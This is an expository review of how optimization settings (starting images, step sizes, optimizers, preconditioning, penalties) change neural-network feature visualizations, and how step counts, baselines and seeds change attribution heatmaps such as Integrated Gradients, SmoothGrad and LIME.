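Activation-maximization images can differ even when the searches start from the same image. In *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis on medical imaging, Carloni (2025) ran six searches for each of eight everyday classes, all from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed seed. The six images for each class were similar but visibly different. Carloni calls this variability "a feature to exploit" because the different images may show more of what the unit has learned, but did not measure the differences or trace their cause.

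Searches from the same start can produce different images for at least two reasons. If a program sets the seed once and then runs six searches in a row, each search draws different random shifts. Even with identical draws, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, and a search that passes close to a basin boundary can amplify a tiny difference. An experiment on starting points therefore needs several runs from each start to separate the effect of the start from this variation.

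*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations it causes in several layers have the same distribution as those caused by real reference images, usually 50 photographs of the class, instead of maximizing an activation. The paper reports averages over three seeds for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, for every method tested. When the pictures were generated from the classifier ResNet-50, CLIP (a separate model that matches images with text) assigned 66.6 percent of VITAL's pictures to the right class, compared with 6.7 percent for the approach of Olah and colleagues. With 3,000 pictures per method, the choice of seeds cannot explain a gap that large.

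However, an average does not show whether the three pictures of one class agree. A rate of 67 percent could mean that CLIP recognizes two thirds of the classes every time and the rest never, or that it recognizes every class in two runs out of three. The method would be stable but fail on certain classes in the first case, and unstable in the second. Three seeds are also too few to look for facets. If one start in ten leads to a facet, three runs will miss it 73 percent of the time. In VITAL, varying the reference images is a better way to find facets. When Görgün and colleagues sorted the photographs of a class into ten clusters and used each cluster as a separate reference set, the pictures covered different parts of the class.

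### Does the size of the starting values matter?

None of these experiments varied the initialization scale, and there seems to be no systematic study of its effect on such images, though there are good reasons to expect one. Suppose a search starts from zero-centered noise of length s, takes a first step of length 1, and then rescales the image to a fixed length, as Erhan and colleagues did. If s is 0.1, the step outweighs the noise, and images from two seeds have a cosine similarity of about 0.99 after one step, because the gradient is nearly the same at two almost blank images. If s is 10, the noise outweighs the step and the similarity stays near 0.01. Rescaling does not remove this difference, because it changes only the length of each image and not its direction.

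A large scale should therefore let seeds reach more optima but also leave more noise in the parts of the image that do not affect the unit. Görgün and colleagues observe that these parts stay mostly unchanged during the search, and make them transparent in the final image.

*Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations* (2019) addresses the scale of the initialization most directly. Its search adjusted the weights of a small image generator instead of the pixels. Across 1,000 random initializations, the classifier assigned the freshly initialized generator's output to the same class. The paper attributes this to the default initial weights, which are so small that they confine the possible starting images to a limited region. To vary the starting point, it moved the generator's output randomly through image space before beginning the search.

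Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, started from plain gray images at 27 brightness levels from black to white, and alternated between optimizing the image and rotating it. For the class "soccer ball", every start produced the hexagonal edges of the ball, although the pictures differed visibly in other ways. They judged levels between 50 and 60 the best by eye, well below the usual middle gray of 127. Their first numerical measure of image quality did not match this judgment, and they then adopted a second one that did, so the measurements are weak evidence for it. The experiment used no random noise, so it did not test the effect of noise scale.

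Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, tested a method designed for biological neurons, whose gradients nobody can compute. The method evolves images over 500 generations of 20, keeping those that produce the strongest response. On units of artificial networks, final activations from ten random starting populations had a standard deviation below 10 percent of their value. The final images differed in their pixels but had similar colors and shapes. They then compared starting from the photographs that activated a unit most with starting from those that activated it least. The choice made no difference in an early layer, but in later layers the most activating photographs still led to somewhat higher activations after 10,000 images.

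Other work on biological neurons usually fits a network to recorded responses and then runs a gradient search on it. These studies fix the image's length (its norm) rather than varying it. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* uses a length of 30 for retinal cells, and *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses 12 and 40 for two areas of the visual cortex. A fixed length keeps contrast comparable between neurons, but it constrains the finished image and leaves open how the size of the initial noise affects the result.

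### A failed search, or a unit with several preferred inputs?

When runs from different starting points produce different images, the search may have failed, or the unit may really respond to several kinds of input. Both can be true of the same unit. The easiest check is to compare the final activations. If one run reaches an activation of 10 and another only 6, the second has probably stopped at a poor optimum or has not finished. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports what looks like a failed search in a model that generates images. One feature's picture was a muddy, crowd-like texture until stronger random transformations turned it into a cable-like structure, which also appeared in the dataset examples. Equal activations are less informative, because meaningless patterns can also activate a unit strongly.

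A drop in activation when the two images are blended does not show that they are separate peaks, because a drop can also occur within a single continuous family of good images. Cadena and colleagues averaged pairs of their diverse images and found that units sensitive to texture responded much less to the averages. Averaging two shifted copies of a striped pattern can cancel the stripes, even though the unit responds to the stripes at every position between the two copies.

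Agreement between runs also needs checking. Görgün and colleagues mapped images of five dog breeds by the activations they caused in a late layer. The images made with Olah and colleagues' method all fell on a single point, far from any real photograph. If different units all yield nearly the same image, agreement between runs for one unit reflects the method more than the unit. Before anyone interprets that agreement, runs for the same unit should be shown to differ less than runs for different units.

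Testing the unit on new photographs would best distinguish the two explanations. Suppose some runs for a unit show cats and others show cars. A researcher could choose photographs of cats, cars and other things without looking at the unit's activations. If both cats and cars activate the unit much more than the other photographs do, the variation between runs reflects what the unit responds to. If the cars don't, the car picture was probably an artifact of the search. The check in *Feature Visualization* was weaker because it used photographs that already activated the unit. Such photographs can show that some fur-like textures activate the unit, but not how many don't.

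Even this test would leave some units unexplained. Nguyen and colleagues describe a unit in the sixth layer of their classifier that responded to photographs of turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells, human faces and trucks. But the search produced something like a turtle wearing goggles whatever image it started from. The unit may respond to several unrelated things, or to a round outline that most of these photographs share, and two attribution methods did not settle which. Since changing the starting image doesn't distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to edit the photographs, for example by removing the round outlines from a truck, and check whether the activation falls.

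## How do step size, number of steps and optimizer change those images?

Searches that start from the same image can produce very different pictures depending on how they update it. The simplest method starts from noise and uses unconstrained gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* reports that this produces fine-grained noise even when the learning rate is carefully tuned.

Suppose, for example, that a unit's activation is L + 3H, where L is the strength of a coarse pattern in the image and H is the strength of a fine one. The gradient with respect to (L, H) is (1, 3) everywhere. Starting from a blank image, gradient ascent with step size η reaches L = ηt and H = 3ηt after t steps, so the fine pattern is always three times as strong as the coarse one, and the step size affects only how quickly both grow.

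In real networks, part of the imbalance probably comes from layers that shrink the image, either by applying a detector at only every second position or by keeping the largest of several neighboring values. The gradient passing back through such a layer reaches some pixels more strongly than their neighbors, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggested another cause in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. In the first layer of their classifiers, the five detectors for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest edges only 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds may need much larger weights on the fine-edge detectors to give them a similar influence. Because the same weights multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, the search would then change fine patterns most.

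The noise also depends on how the network was trained. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the same gradient search, without penalties or random transformations, on ordinary classifiers and adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training slightly alters every training image to raise the loss as much as possible, so that the network learns to withstand such changes. The search on ordinary networks mostly produced images that looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image, while each unit in the adversarially trained networks gave a recognizable pattern that was the same from different starts. Since the search was identical, the fine patterns reflect a real sensitivity of ordinary networks. Removing them makes a picture easier to read but leaves out something the unit responds to.

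### The 2017 recipe and preconditioning

The method in *Feature Visualization* combines random transformations with a change of coordinates. Before each step, it applies the shifts and rotations described earlier, rescales the image by up to 5 percent, and shifts it a second time by up to 8 pixels. In effect, the optimizer maximizes the average activation over all these transformations rather than the activation of the untransformed image.

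The change of coordinates does not change the objective. The search adjusts the strengths of waves of different widths, or frequencies, instead of pixel values, and a Fourier transform can build any image from these waves. Olah and colleagues scaled the frequencies to have equal energy. Photographs have far more energy in broad waves than in narrow ones, so after this scaling, a step of the same size changes coarse patterns more than fine ones. They also replaced red, green and blue with three color mixtures that are uncorrelated in the training images.

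If x = Mz turns the new coordinates z into pixels x, then a gradient step in z changes the pixels by

ηMMᵀ∇a(x)

instead of η∇a(x). This is called preconditioning. As long as M is invertible, the change is zero only where the gradient is zero, so every peak stays where it was. In the example with L + 3H, a factor of 1/10 for the fine pattern divides its steps by 100, and the picture becomes mostly coarse.

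Although the peaks stay in place, the search may reach a different one. Take the activation

a(u, v) = ½(u² + v²) − ¼(u⁴ + v⁴) − u²v²,

where u is the strength of a coarse pattern and v the strength of a fine one. For positive strengths, it has two equally high peaks: the coarse pattern alone, at (1, 0), and the fine pattern alone, at (0, 1). From (0.1, 0.2), plain gradient ascent with small steps ends at the fine pattern. If the search moves only a quarter as fast in v, it ends at the coarse pattern instead.

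Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this happens with real units. Their ordinary gradient ascent had not converged, so it might have reached the same images if run for longer. But when they turned off all other constraints, the preconditioner seemed to reduce the fine patterns, which suggested that it led to different optima. They add that the hyperparameters make a fair comparison difficult. The reduction in fine patterns doesn't establish that the optima differ, because a search that adds fine patterns slowly will show fewer of them until it converges, whichever optimum it reaches.

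Results from newer networks fit the view that preconditioning mostly delays the noise. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, and found that the pictures had much more high-frequency energy than photographs. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the fine patterns eventually come through in very deep networks. They also compared the method with a search in pixel coordinates that used the same ten transformations. On three modern networks, the method's frequency coordinates brought the pictures only 3 to 5 percent closer to real photographs of the class, as measured by activations in intermediate layers.

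Preconditioning affects the result of any search that stops after a fixed number of steps. As with early stopping in least squares, the image stays close to its starting values along directions in which the search moves slowly. The choice of coordinates therefore acts like an implicit penalty on fine patterns, and the number of steps determines its strength.

### How far the search travels

Published recipes differ widely. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) used only 20 steps, with random scaling, shifting and blurring before each one.

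| Work | What the search adjusts | Optimizer | Learning rate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | frequencies and mixed colors | Adam | 0.05 | 2,560 |
| *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* | pixels | gradient rescaled to length 1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Fel and colleagues | angles of waves | NAdam, a variant of Adam | 1.0 | 256 |
| *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* | compressed image | Adam | 0.05 | 100 |

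The learning rates in the table are not comparable because their effect depends on the optimizer and the coordinates. Adam moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the step is instead the learning rate times a gradient of length 1, a rate of 0.1 moves the whole image by a distance of 0.1. When the coordinates are angles in radians, a rate of 1.0 shifts a wave by about a sixth of a cycle. A user who copies a learning rate without its optimizer and coordinates is therefore running a different search.

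A suitable step size also depends on the starting image. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and changes it to activate a unit more strongly. Step sizes that worked from noise could be too large for this, because the image moved far from the photograph in the first few steps and never returned. Similarly, in the earlier one-pixel example, a single step from −2 with a step size of 0.1 moved the image into the other basin.

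All four recipes in the table stop after a fixed number of steps, and Zhu and Cangelosi use the same kind of stopping criterion. The right number varies even within one network. In *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network*, Webb, Lei and colleagues (2018) visualized a classifier for two types of white blood cell, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. After too many steps, the images looked "blown out" and lost their finer detail. Some channels developed faster than others in the same layer, and deeper layers generally needed more steps. A fixed step count can therefore make one layer's features look simpler than another's only because their optimization is less complete.

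*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* tested step size and number of steps together. In it, Szokalski and Modrzejewski visualized one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise from a latent, a compressed version of the image. They optimized the latent, then used a decoder to turn the result into a picture. For two of the layer's raw channels and two features of an SAE for the same layer, they tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with 100, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

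At a learning rate of 0.001, the optimization did not converge within 100 or 200 steps. At 0.05 and 0.1, the images were clear after 100 steps but had visible high-frequency artifacts after 1,000 or 2,000. For one raw channel, the clear images showed hills and trees. A rate of 0.01 also gave a coherent image for that channel after 1,000 steps. Szokalski and Modrzejewski used a rate of 0.05 and 100 steps for everything else.

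The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps accounts for most of this pattern. With Adam, this product is roughly the most that any one value can change, and most latent values lie between −3 and 3. The unfinished runs had products of 0.1 and 0.2, so their images could hardly change from the starting image. The runs that produced clear pictures had products between 5 and 10, and those with artifacts had products between 50 and 200.

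Szokalski and Modrzejewski describe the 100-step runs as converged, but the images kept changing with more steps, passing through a clear stage before becoming noisier. In *Feature Visualization*, by contrast, longer runs kept improving the images. The random transformations may explain the difference, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the step count for their diffusion study before tuning the transformations and did not revisit it in their published sweeps.

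### Comparing optimizers

There seems to be no systematic comparison of gradient-based optimizers on this task. Olah and colleagues computed the direction of steepest ascent under a distance that counts only the largest pixel change, and it contains more high-frequency noise than the ordinary gradient. That direction is the sign of the gradient, which Adam's steps resemble when gradients are steady, so Adam applied directly to pixels may well produce noisier images than plain gradient ascent.

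Adam also interacts with preconditioning, because it rescales the gradient in the coordinates the user chose. Scaling fine patterns by 1/10 makes their steps 100 times smaller under gradient ascent, but only about 10 times smaller under Adam. Changing the optimizer in a preconditioned search therefore changes the balance between coarse and fine patterns as well as the speed.

Xiao and Kreiman compared only optimizers that work without gradients, as experiments on living neurons require. They used network units in place of neurons, and each optimizer adjusted the numerical code from which a generator network produces an image. Their genetic algorithm keeps a population of codes, recombines the ones that produce strong responses, and changes some entries at random. The finite-difference method nudges one code in random directions and estimates the gradient from the changes in response. Natural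 evolution strategies (NES) works similarly but also adapts the size of the nudges. Each method could test 10,000 images on the unit.

When the units responded without noise, the three methods reached similar activations in the earlier layers, and the genetic algorithm did slightly worse in the later ones. Xiao and Kreiman then added random noise to imitate real neurons, whose responses to the same image vary. With noise, the genetic algorithm did at least as well as the others in every layer they tested. The finite-difference method did worst in every layer and often failed to find an image that strongly activated the unit. Xiao and Kreiman had retuned each method for the noisy case, so poor settings probably don't explain why the ranking changed.

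They also varied the genetic algorithm's five settings one at a time on 40 units. Results were poor only at extremes, such as a population of one or no random changes, and a wide range of other values led to similar activations. On a simple artificial unit whose best image they already knew, the method found essentially that image in most cases. These results are good evidence that the method finds images that strongly activate a unit without careful tuning. But the comparisons between settings and between optimizers measured only activation, and images with the same activation can look different.

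### Penalties that change the question

Penalties are objective settings, but the usual way of applying them also gives the step size a role in the objective. Yosinski and colleagues changed the image after every gradient step with an operation r:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x)).

They used four such operations. One shrinks all pixel values by a fraction θ, and another blurs the image every few steps. The third sets pixels with small values to zero, and the fourth does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation.

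The shrinking operation is r(x) = (1 − θ)x. If the gradient has a constant value g, the image settles at x = gη(1 − θ)/θ. This is exactly the optimum for a penalty of ½λ‖x‖² with

λ = θ / (η(1 − θ)).

Halving the step size with θ fixed therefore doubles the penalty. θ also controls how much of the starting image survives. With θ = 0.3, less than 3 percent of it remains after ten steps, while with θ = 0.0001, about 90 percent remains after a thousand. Yosinski and colleagues point out that r need not correspond to any penalty. In that case, the finished picture may not optimize any written objective.

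They drew 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the resulting pictures and kept four combinations that complemented each other:

| Shrinking θ | Blur width | Pixels removed for small values | Pixels removed for small contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90% |

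For the "gorilla" unit, all four combinations of settings gave recognizable gorillas in different styles. The first showed a few important regions, the second showed fine detail, and the third showed smooth, broad shapes. All four support the conclusion that the unit responds to gorillas, but they don't establish whether fur texture or overall shape matters more, because the penalties largely determine which of them appears. Yosinski and colleagues judged the third combination best overall and used it for most of their other pictures, but they recommend looking at all four together.

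The best penalties also differ by type of unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested total variation (the average difference between neighboring values), gradient smoothing, a range penalty on latent values beyond ±3, and a moment penalty that keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. They tuned one group of settings at a time on six raw channels and six SAE features.

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
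|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Range penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moment penalty | 0 | 0.5 |

A total variation weight of 0.5 cleaned up most raw channels but began to wash out the structure in most SAE features. Both groups had exceptions. For example, one raw channel had feather-like textures that any amount of total variation smoothed away. The cable-like picture that strong random transformations brought out for SAE feature 14 also appeared under the moment penalty and, in some runs, the range penalty. Getting the same picture from three different changes to the objective is better evidence that it is right than getting it from only one. For another feature, stronger range penalties produced first colorful abstract patterns and then a reddish-brown mass, and there was no evidence for which was right.

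The starting image had an even larger effect. All twelve searches produced only noise when they started from random noise. The pictures became coherent only when the search started from a "prior image", which the diffusion model had generated while the researchers amplified the same channel or feature. They set the amplification strength to 50 for raw channels and 500 for SAE features, hoping to get a recognizable object without determining the result in advance. It is unclear how well this worked, because at one stage of denoising the pictures for one feature, which otherwise showed human figures, were plain and resembled the prior image.

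### Building natural images into the search

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, replaces penalties with a fixed constraint. A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude (strength) and phase (position). MACO fixes all magnitudes at the average for natural photographs. They optimize only the phases because people recognize objects mainly from phase. The constraint removes the penalty weight λ and halves the number of values to optimize. The only random transformations left are cropping and added noise.

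On three modern networks, MACO's pictures were 19 to 40 percent closer to real photographs of the class than those of the 2017 method. Six other classifiers also recognized MACO's pictures more often. For example, DenseNet recognized 84 percent of the pictures MACO made from one transformer, and 32 percent of those the 2017 method made. However, pictures that resemble photographs score higher on these measures, and MACO partly builds in that resemblance.

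More natural pictures activated the class unit less. With cropping and noise, MACO's pictures reached an activation of about 5. Without either, they reached 11.7 but looked less like photographs. For the 2017 method, removing the transformations raised the activation from 3.2 to 12.4. Activation alone would favor the less natural pictures, so the user has to decide how much activation to give up for a natural appearance.

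Stronger constraints make it harder to tell what in an image comes from the network. The strongest constraints use a generator trained on photographs, such as the one Xiao and Kreiman used, which can produce detailed objects from a weak signal. Olah and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues, and Fel and colleagues all warn that the viewer then cannot separate what the classifier has learned from what the generator adds. Webb and colleagues doubt that this is a serious problem, because a generator may just give the features a realistic form. Their argument works if the user only wants to know which of several familiar objects a unit prefers, but it is weaker if the question is whether the network has learned the whole object or only a texture, since the generator may fill in the rest.

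Adversarial training avoids the problem at the visualization stage because the pictures need no constraint. But training then introduces the preference for human-recognizable patterns, and the pictures show what the adversarially trained network has learned, not what an ordinary network with the same architecture has learned.

### What choosing by eye can hide

Yosinski and colleagues and the diffusion study both chose their settings by looking at the pictures. Szokalski and Modrzejewski explain that there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is to people. Activation is not a substitute, because an image can score high on it and still be hard to interpret. One of their raw channels normally had activations between 3 and 5, and the search reached 14.3 with an image that was a jumble of animal parts.

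Choosing the clearest of many pictures raises the chance of picking one that resembles an object by accident. If each picture in a grid of 16 had an independent 10 percent chance of such a resemblance, 81 percent of grids would contain at least one. The real risk is smaller because neighboring settings give similar pictures, but it isn't zero. In the diffusion study, a house-like shape appeared for one channel at a certain amplification strength. The researchers rejected it because the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same seed, a check that would be easy to run routinely. They also tested adding noise to the latent to match the diffusion model's expected input. Results with and without the noise were mixed, and neither was consistently better, so they ran every feature both ways and reported the better result.

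The study's main examples, SAE features 9984 (diagonal compositions) and 10331 (human figures), were not in the sweeps, so nobody tuned the penalties specifically to make these two look good. Yosinski and colleagues likewise used a single combination of settings for every convolutional channel in their overview.

Selection by eye also removes patterns that the network uses but people find meaningless. Olah and colleagues note that blurring suppresses real edges along with noise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature, an accidental cue that a network relies on, may require an image with an unnatural frequency spectrum. Suppose a medical classifier recognizes one hospital's scans by a faint, fine grain from its scanner. A strong smoothness penalty would erase the grain, and an auditor looking at the cleaner picture would not see the fault.

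Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people predict a network's behavior. They showed 174 participants pictures for an output unit, followed by two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People who saw MACO's pictures did significantly better than people who saw pictures from the 2017 method. The scores of this second group did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no pictures. Researchers can use such a test to compare settings without judging how attractive the pictures are. This test covered only output units, which stand for named classes, so it doesn't show which settings would help with the hidden units that researchers most need pictures to understand.

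## How much do attribution heatmaps change with their settings?

For one kind of heatmap, simple addition can reveal that the user chose too few steps. The method is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined by

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A computer can't evaluate this integral exactly for a real network, so it averages the gradient at m points along the line from x′ to x. The user chooses m and x′.

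Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the plain gradient with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although going from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the correct score of 1. The slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so it averages 0.5, which is then multiplied by the distance of 2.

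Suppose the user divides the line into m equal steps and takes the gradient at the right endpoint of each step. With three steps, the points are 0.67, 1.33 and 2. Only the first lies on the slope, so the score is 2 × 1/3 = 0.67.

| Steps | Points on the slope | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 12 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

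A user who doesn't know the exact score can still find the error. Exact Integrated Gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and computing that difference takes only two runs of the network. Here the difference is 1 − 0 = 1, so a score of 0.67 is a third too low. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step instead would give exactly 1 with two steps, so the position of the points is also a solver setting.

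The check can miss errors when there are several inputs. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the sum equals the sum of the scores' integration errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel. For example, for g(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), three steps give scores of 0.67 and −0.67. These add up to the correct total of 0, but the exact scores are 1 and −1.

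*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, adds a second check, which correlates the scores from m steps with those from 2m steps. This helps when errors cancel in the sum, but it can also fail. Most software sets the slope of a ReLU at its corner to zero. In the example above, any odd number of steps then gives the same score as twice that number. Three and six steps, for instance, both give 0.67. The function g passes both checks at three steps. Comparing the individual scores with those from a much larger number of steps, such as 100, would expose the error.

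### How many steps real networks need

Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual range at 20 to 300 gradient calls. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared smaller numbers of calls with 300 on the image classifier AlexNet and found 128 sufficient. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which scores routes through a network instead of pixels, varied the number of calls from 8 to 512. Even with 8 calls, the sum of the scores was within 1 percent of the output difference. With 64, the highest-ranked routes overlapped with the reference by more than 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

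Language models can need more integration steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500. The integration error leveled off near 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, but it fluctuated more for a Qwen model, for which the paper used 1,000. The right number can also vary between calculations for the same model. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference prompts and 2,048 for the other five. Adjusting the number to each input is more sensible than copying a default, because the completeness check takes almost no extra computation.

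The check is useless for some newer variants. *IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a transformer's output among its layers, credits each step with the change in output it produces. These changes add up to the right total for any number of steps, so a correct sum is not evidence of accuracy.

### Why no sum settles the baseline

Moving the baseline in the one-variable example from 0 to 1 changes the exact score from 1 to 0, because f is already 1 at x = 1. Both scores pass the completeness check because it compares each with a different total.

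The baseline can change the explanation even when the total stays the same. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1):

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three explanations are exact, and the scores in each add up to 1. The baselines also follow the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose one at which the network's output is near zero. The scores differ because each explanation measures the change from a different baseline. With the baseline (1, 0), x₁ never changes, so its score must be 0.

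As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, the baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Many programs use a black baseline for images, but objects can also be black. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero and so is its score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem for maps multiplied by the pixel values, which never highlight a black ball on a white background even when the classifier recognizes it correctly.

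Benchmark scores seem to offer a way to choose a baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 ImageNet images, using the Insertion score minus the Deletion score. Insertion is the deletion test in reverse, and tracks how quickly the network's confidence rises as the most important pixels return to an empty image. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average color and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's proposed method, which follows a different path from baseline to image, varied by only 0.03.

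But these benchmarks also need a baseline, meaning the values that replace the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, this choice determines which attribution method scores best. If the Deletion test fills removed pixels with zeros, Integrated Gradients and the sliding patch get the best possible score. If it fills them with uniform random noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. Using the benchmark to choose an attribution method's baseline therefore replaces one arbitrary choice with another, the benchmark's own baseline.

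Averaging over many baselines reduces the dependence on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including Expected Gradients, which usually draws its baselines from the training data. In the product example, averaging over all three baselines gives each input 0.5. However, if the data contained (1, 0) far more often than (0, 1), most of the credit would go to x₂. The user still has to justify the set of baselines, but "compared with typical data" is often easier to justify than "compared with black". A specific question can also determine the choice of baseline. Someone who wants to know why a scan looks diseased rather than healthy has good reason to use a healthy scan.

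### Four other methods and their settings

As a formula, SmoothGrad's average over N noisy copies of the image is

M(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇f(x + εₙ), with each εₙ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it because a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to people. They recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They judged both settings by eye, and the best noise level varied from image to image. Display settings also matter. A few pixels often have such extreme values that the rest of the map looks almost black, so Smilkov and colleagues suggest capping values at the 99th percentile.

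The sliding patch, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), gives position i the score

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the patch at i).

Besides the width and color of the patch, the user chooses the stride, which is the distance it moves each time.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME. For an image divided into S superpixels, each random sample is a list z of ones (visible) and zeros (grayed out). LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs by minimizing

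Σ π(zₙ)(f(xₙ) − w₀ − w·zₙ)² + a penalty on w,

where xₙ is the image with the superpixels in zₙ grayed out, and π gives more weight to samples close to the original image. The fitted weight wₖ is the score of superpixel k. The settings are the superpixels, the number of samples, the seed, the penalty and the width of π, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The learned mask comes from Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. With m(u) = 0 for a pixel left alone and 1 for a fully blurred one, the full objective is

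λ₁ Σ m(u) + λ₂ Σ ‖∇m(u)‖^β + E[f(the image blurred according to m)].

In the smoothness penalty, ∇m(u) is the difference between neighboring mask values, and β determines how much larger the penalty is for a sharp edge than for a gradual one. E is the average over random shifts, here of up to three pixels, which keeps the mask from depending on one exact alignment.

The default settings were λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01 and β = 3, with 300 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.1. The search adjusted a 28 × 28 mask, which the program enlarged to the image's size and smoothed. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The starting mask was the smallest centered circle that removed 99 percent of the class score, measured against a fully blurred image.

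The weight λ₁ sets how much the class probability must fall to justify blurring a given area, and nothing about the network determines the right value. At 0.0001, ignoring the smoothness penalty, blurring one of the 784 mask cells improves the objective if it lowers the class probability by more than 0.0001, and blurring the whole image adds a penalty of less than 0.08. With a λ₁ ten times as large, a cell has to lower the probability by more than 0.001, so the best mask is usually smaller.

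How the pixels are hidden can matter even more. When Fong and Vedaldi replaced pixels with a constant color instead of blurring them, one of the resulting masks formed sharp shapes in the sky rather than covering the pole it was supposed to hide. The network no longer recognized the pole, but a reader looking at this mask would conclude that the evidence for the pole had been in the sky.

### The SAM study

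In 2020, Bansal and colleagues published what they described as the first systematic study of how heatmaps depend on these settings. They used two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each. From the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, they drew 1,735 that all four networks classified correctly. They made a reference map for each image, changed one setting at a time, and measured how similar the new maps were to the reference. The supplementary materials for *SAM* give the average SSIM, which is 1 for identical maps:

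| Setting | Reference | Compared with | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained GoogLeNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad: noisy copies | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sliding patch: width in pixels | 29 | 5, 17, 41, 53 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Sliding patch: width in pixels | 53 | 52, 54 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
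| LIME: seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Learned mask: seed | 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For the ordinary networks, LIME's heatmaps changed the most, even though its runs differed only in the random seed. Bansal and colleagues used 50 superpixels in every run. The LIME heatmaps were still very similar by a measure based on the directions of edges. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the superpixels, whose outlines stay the same whatever scores they receive. A user who looks only at the outlines could miss changes in the scores.

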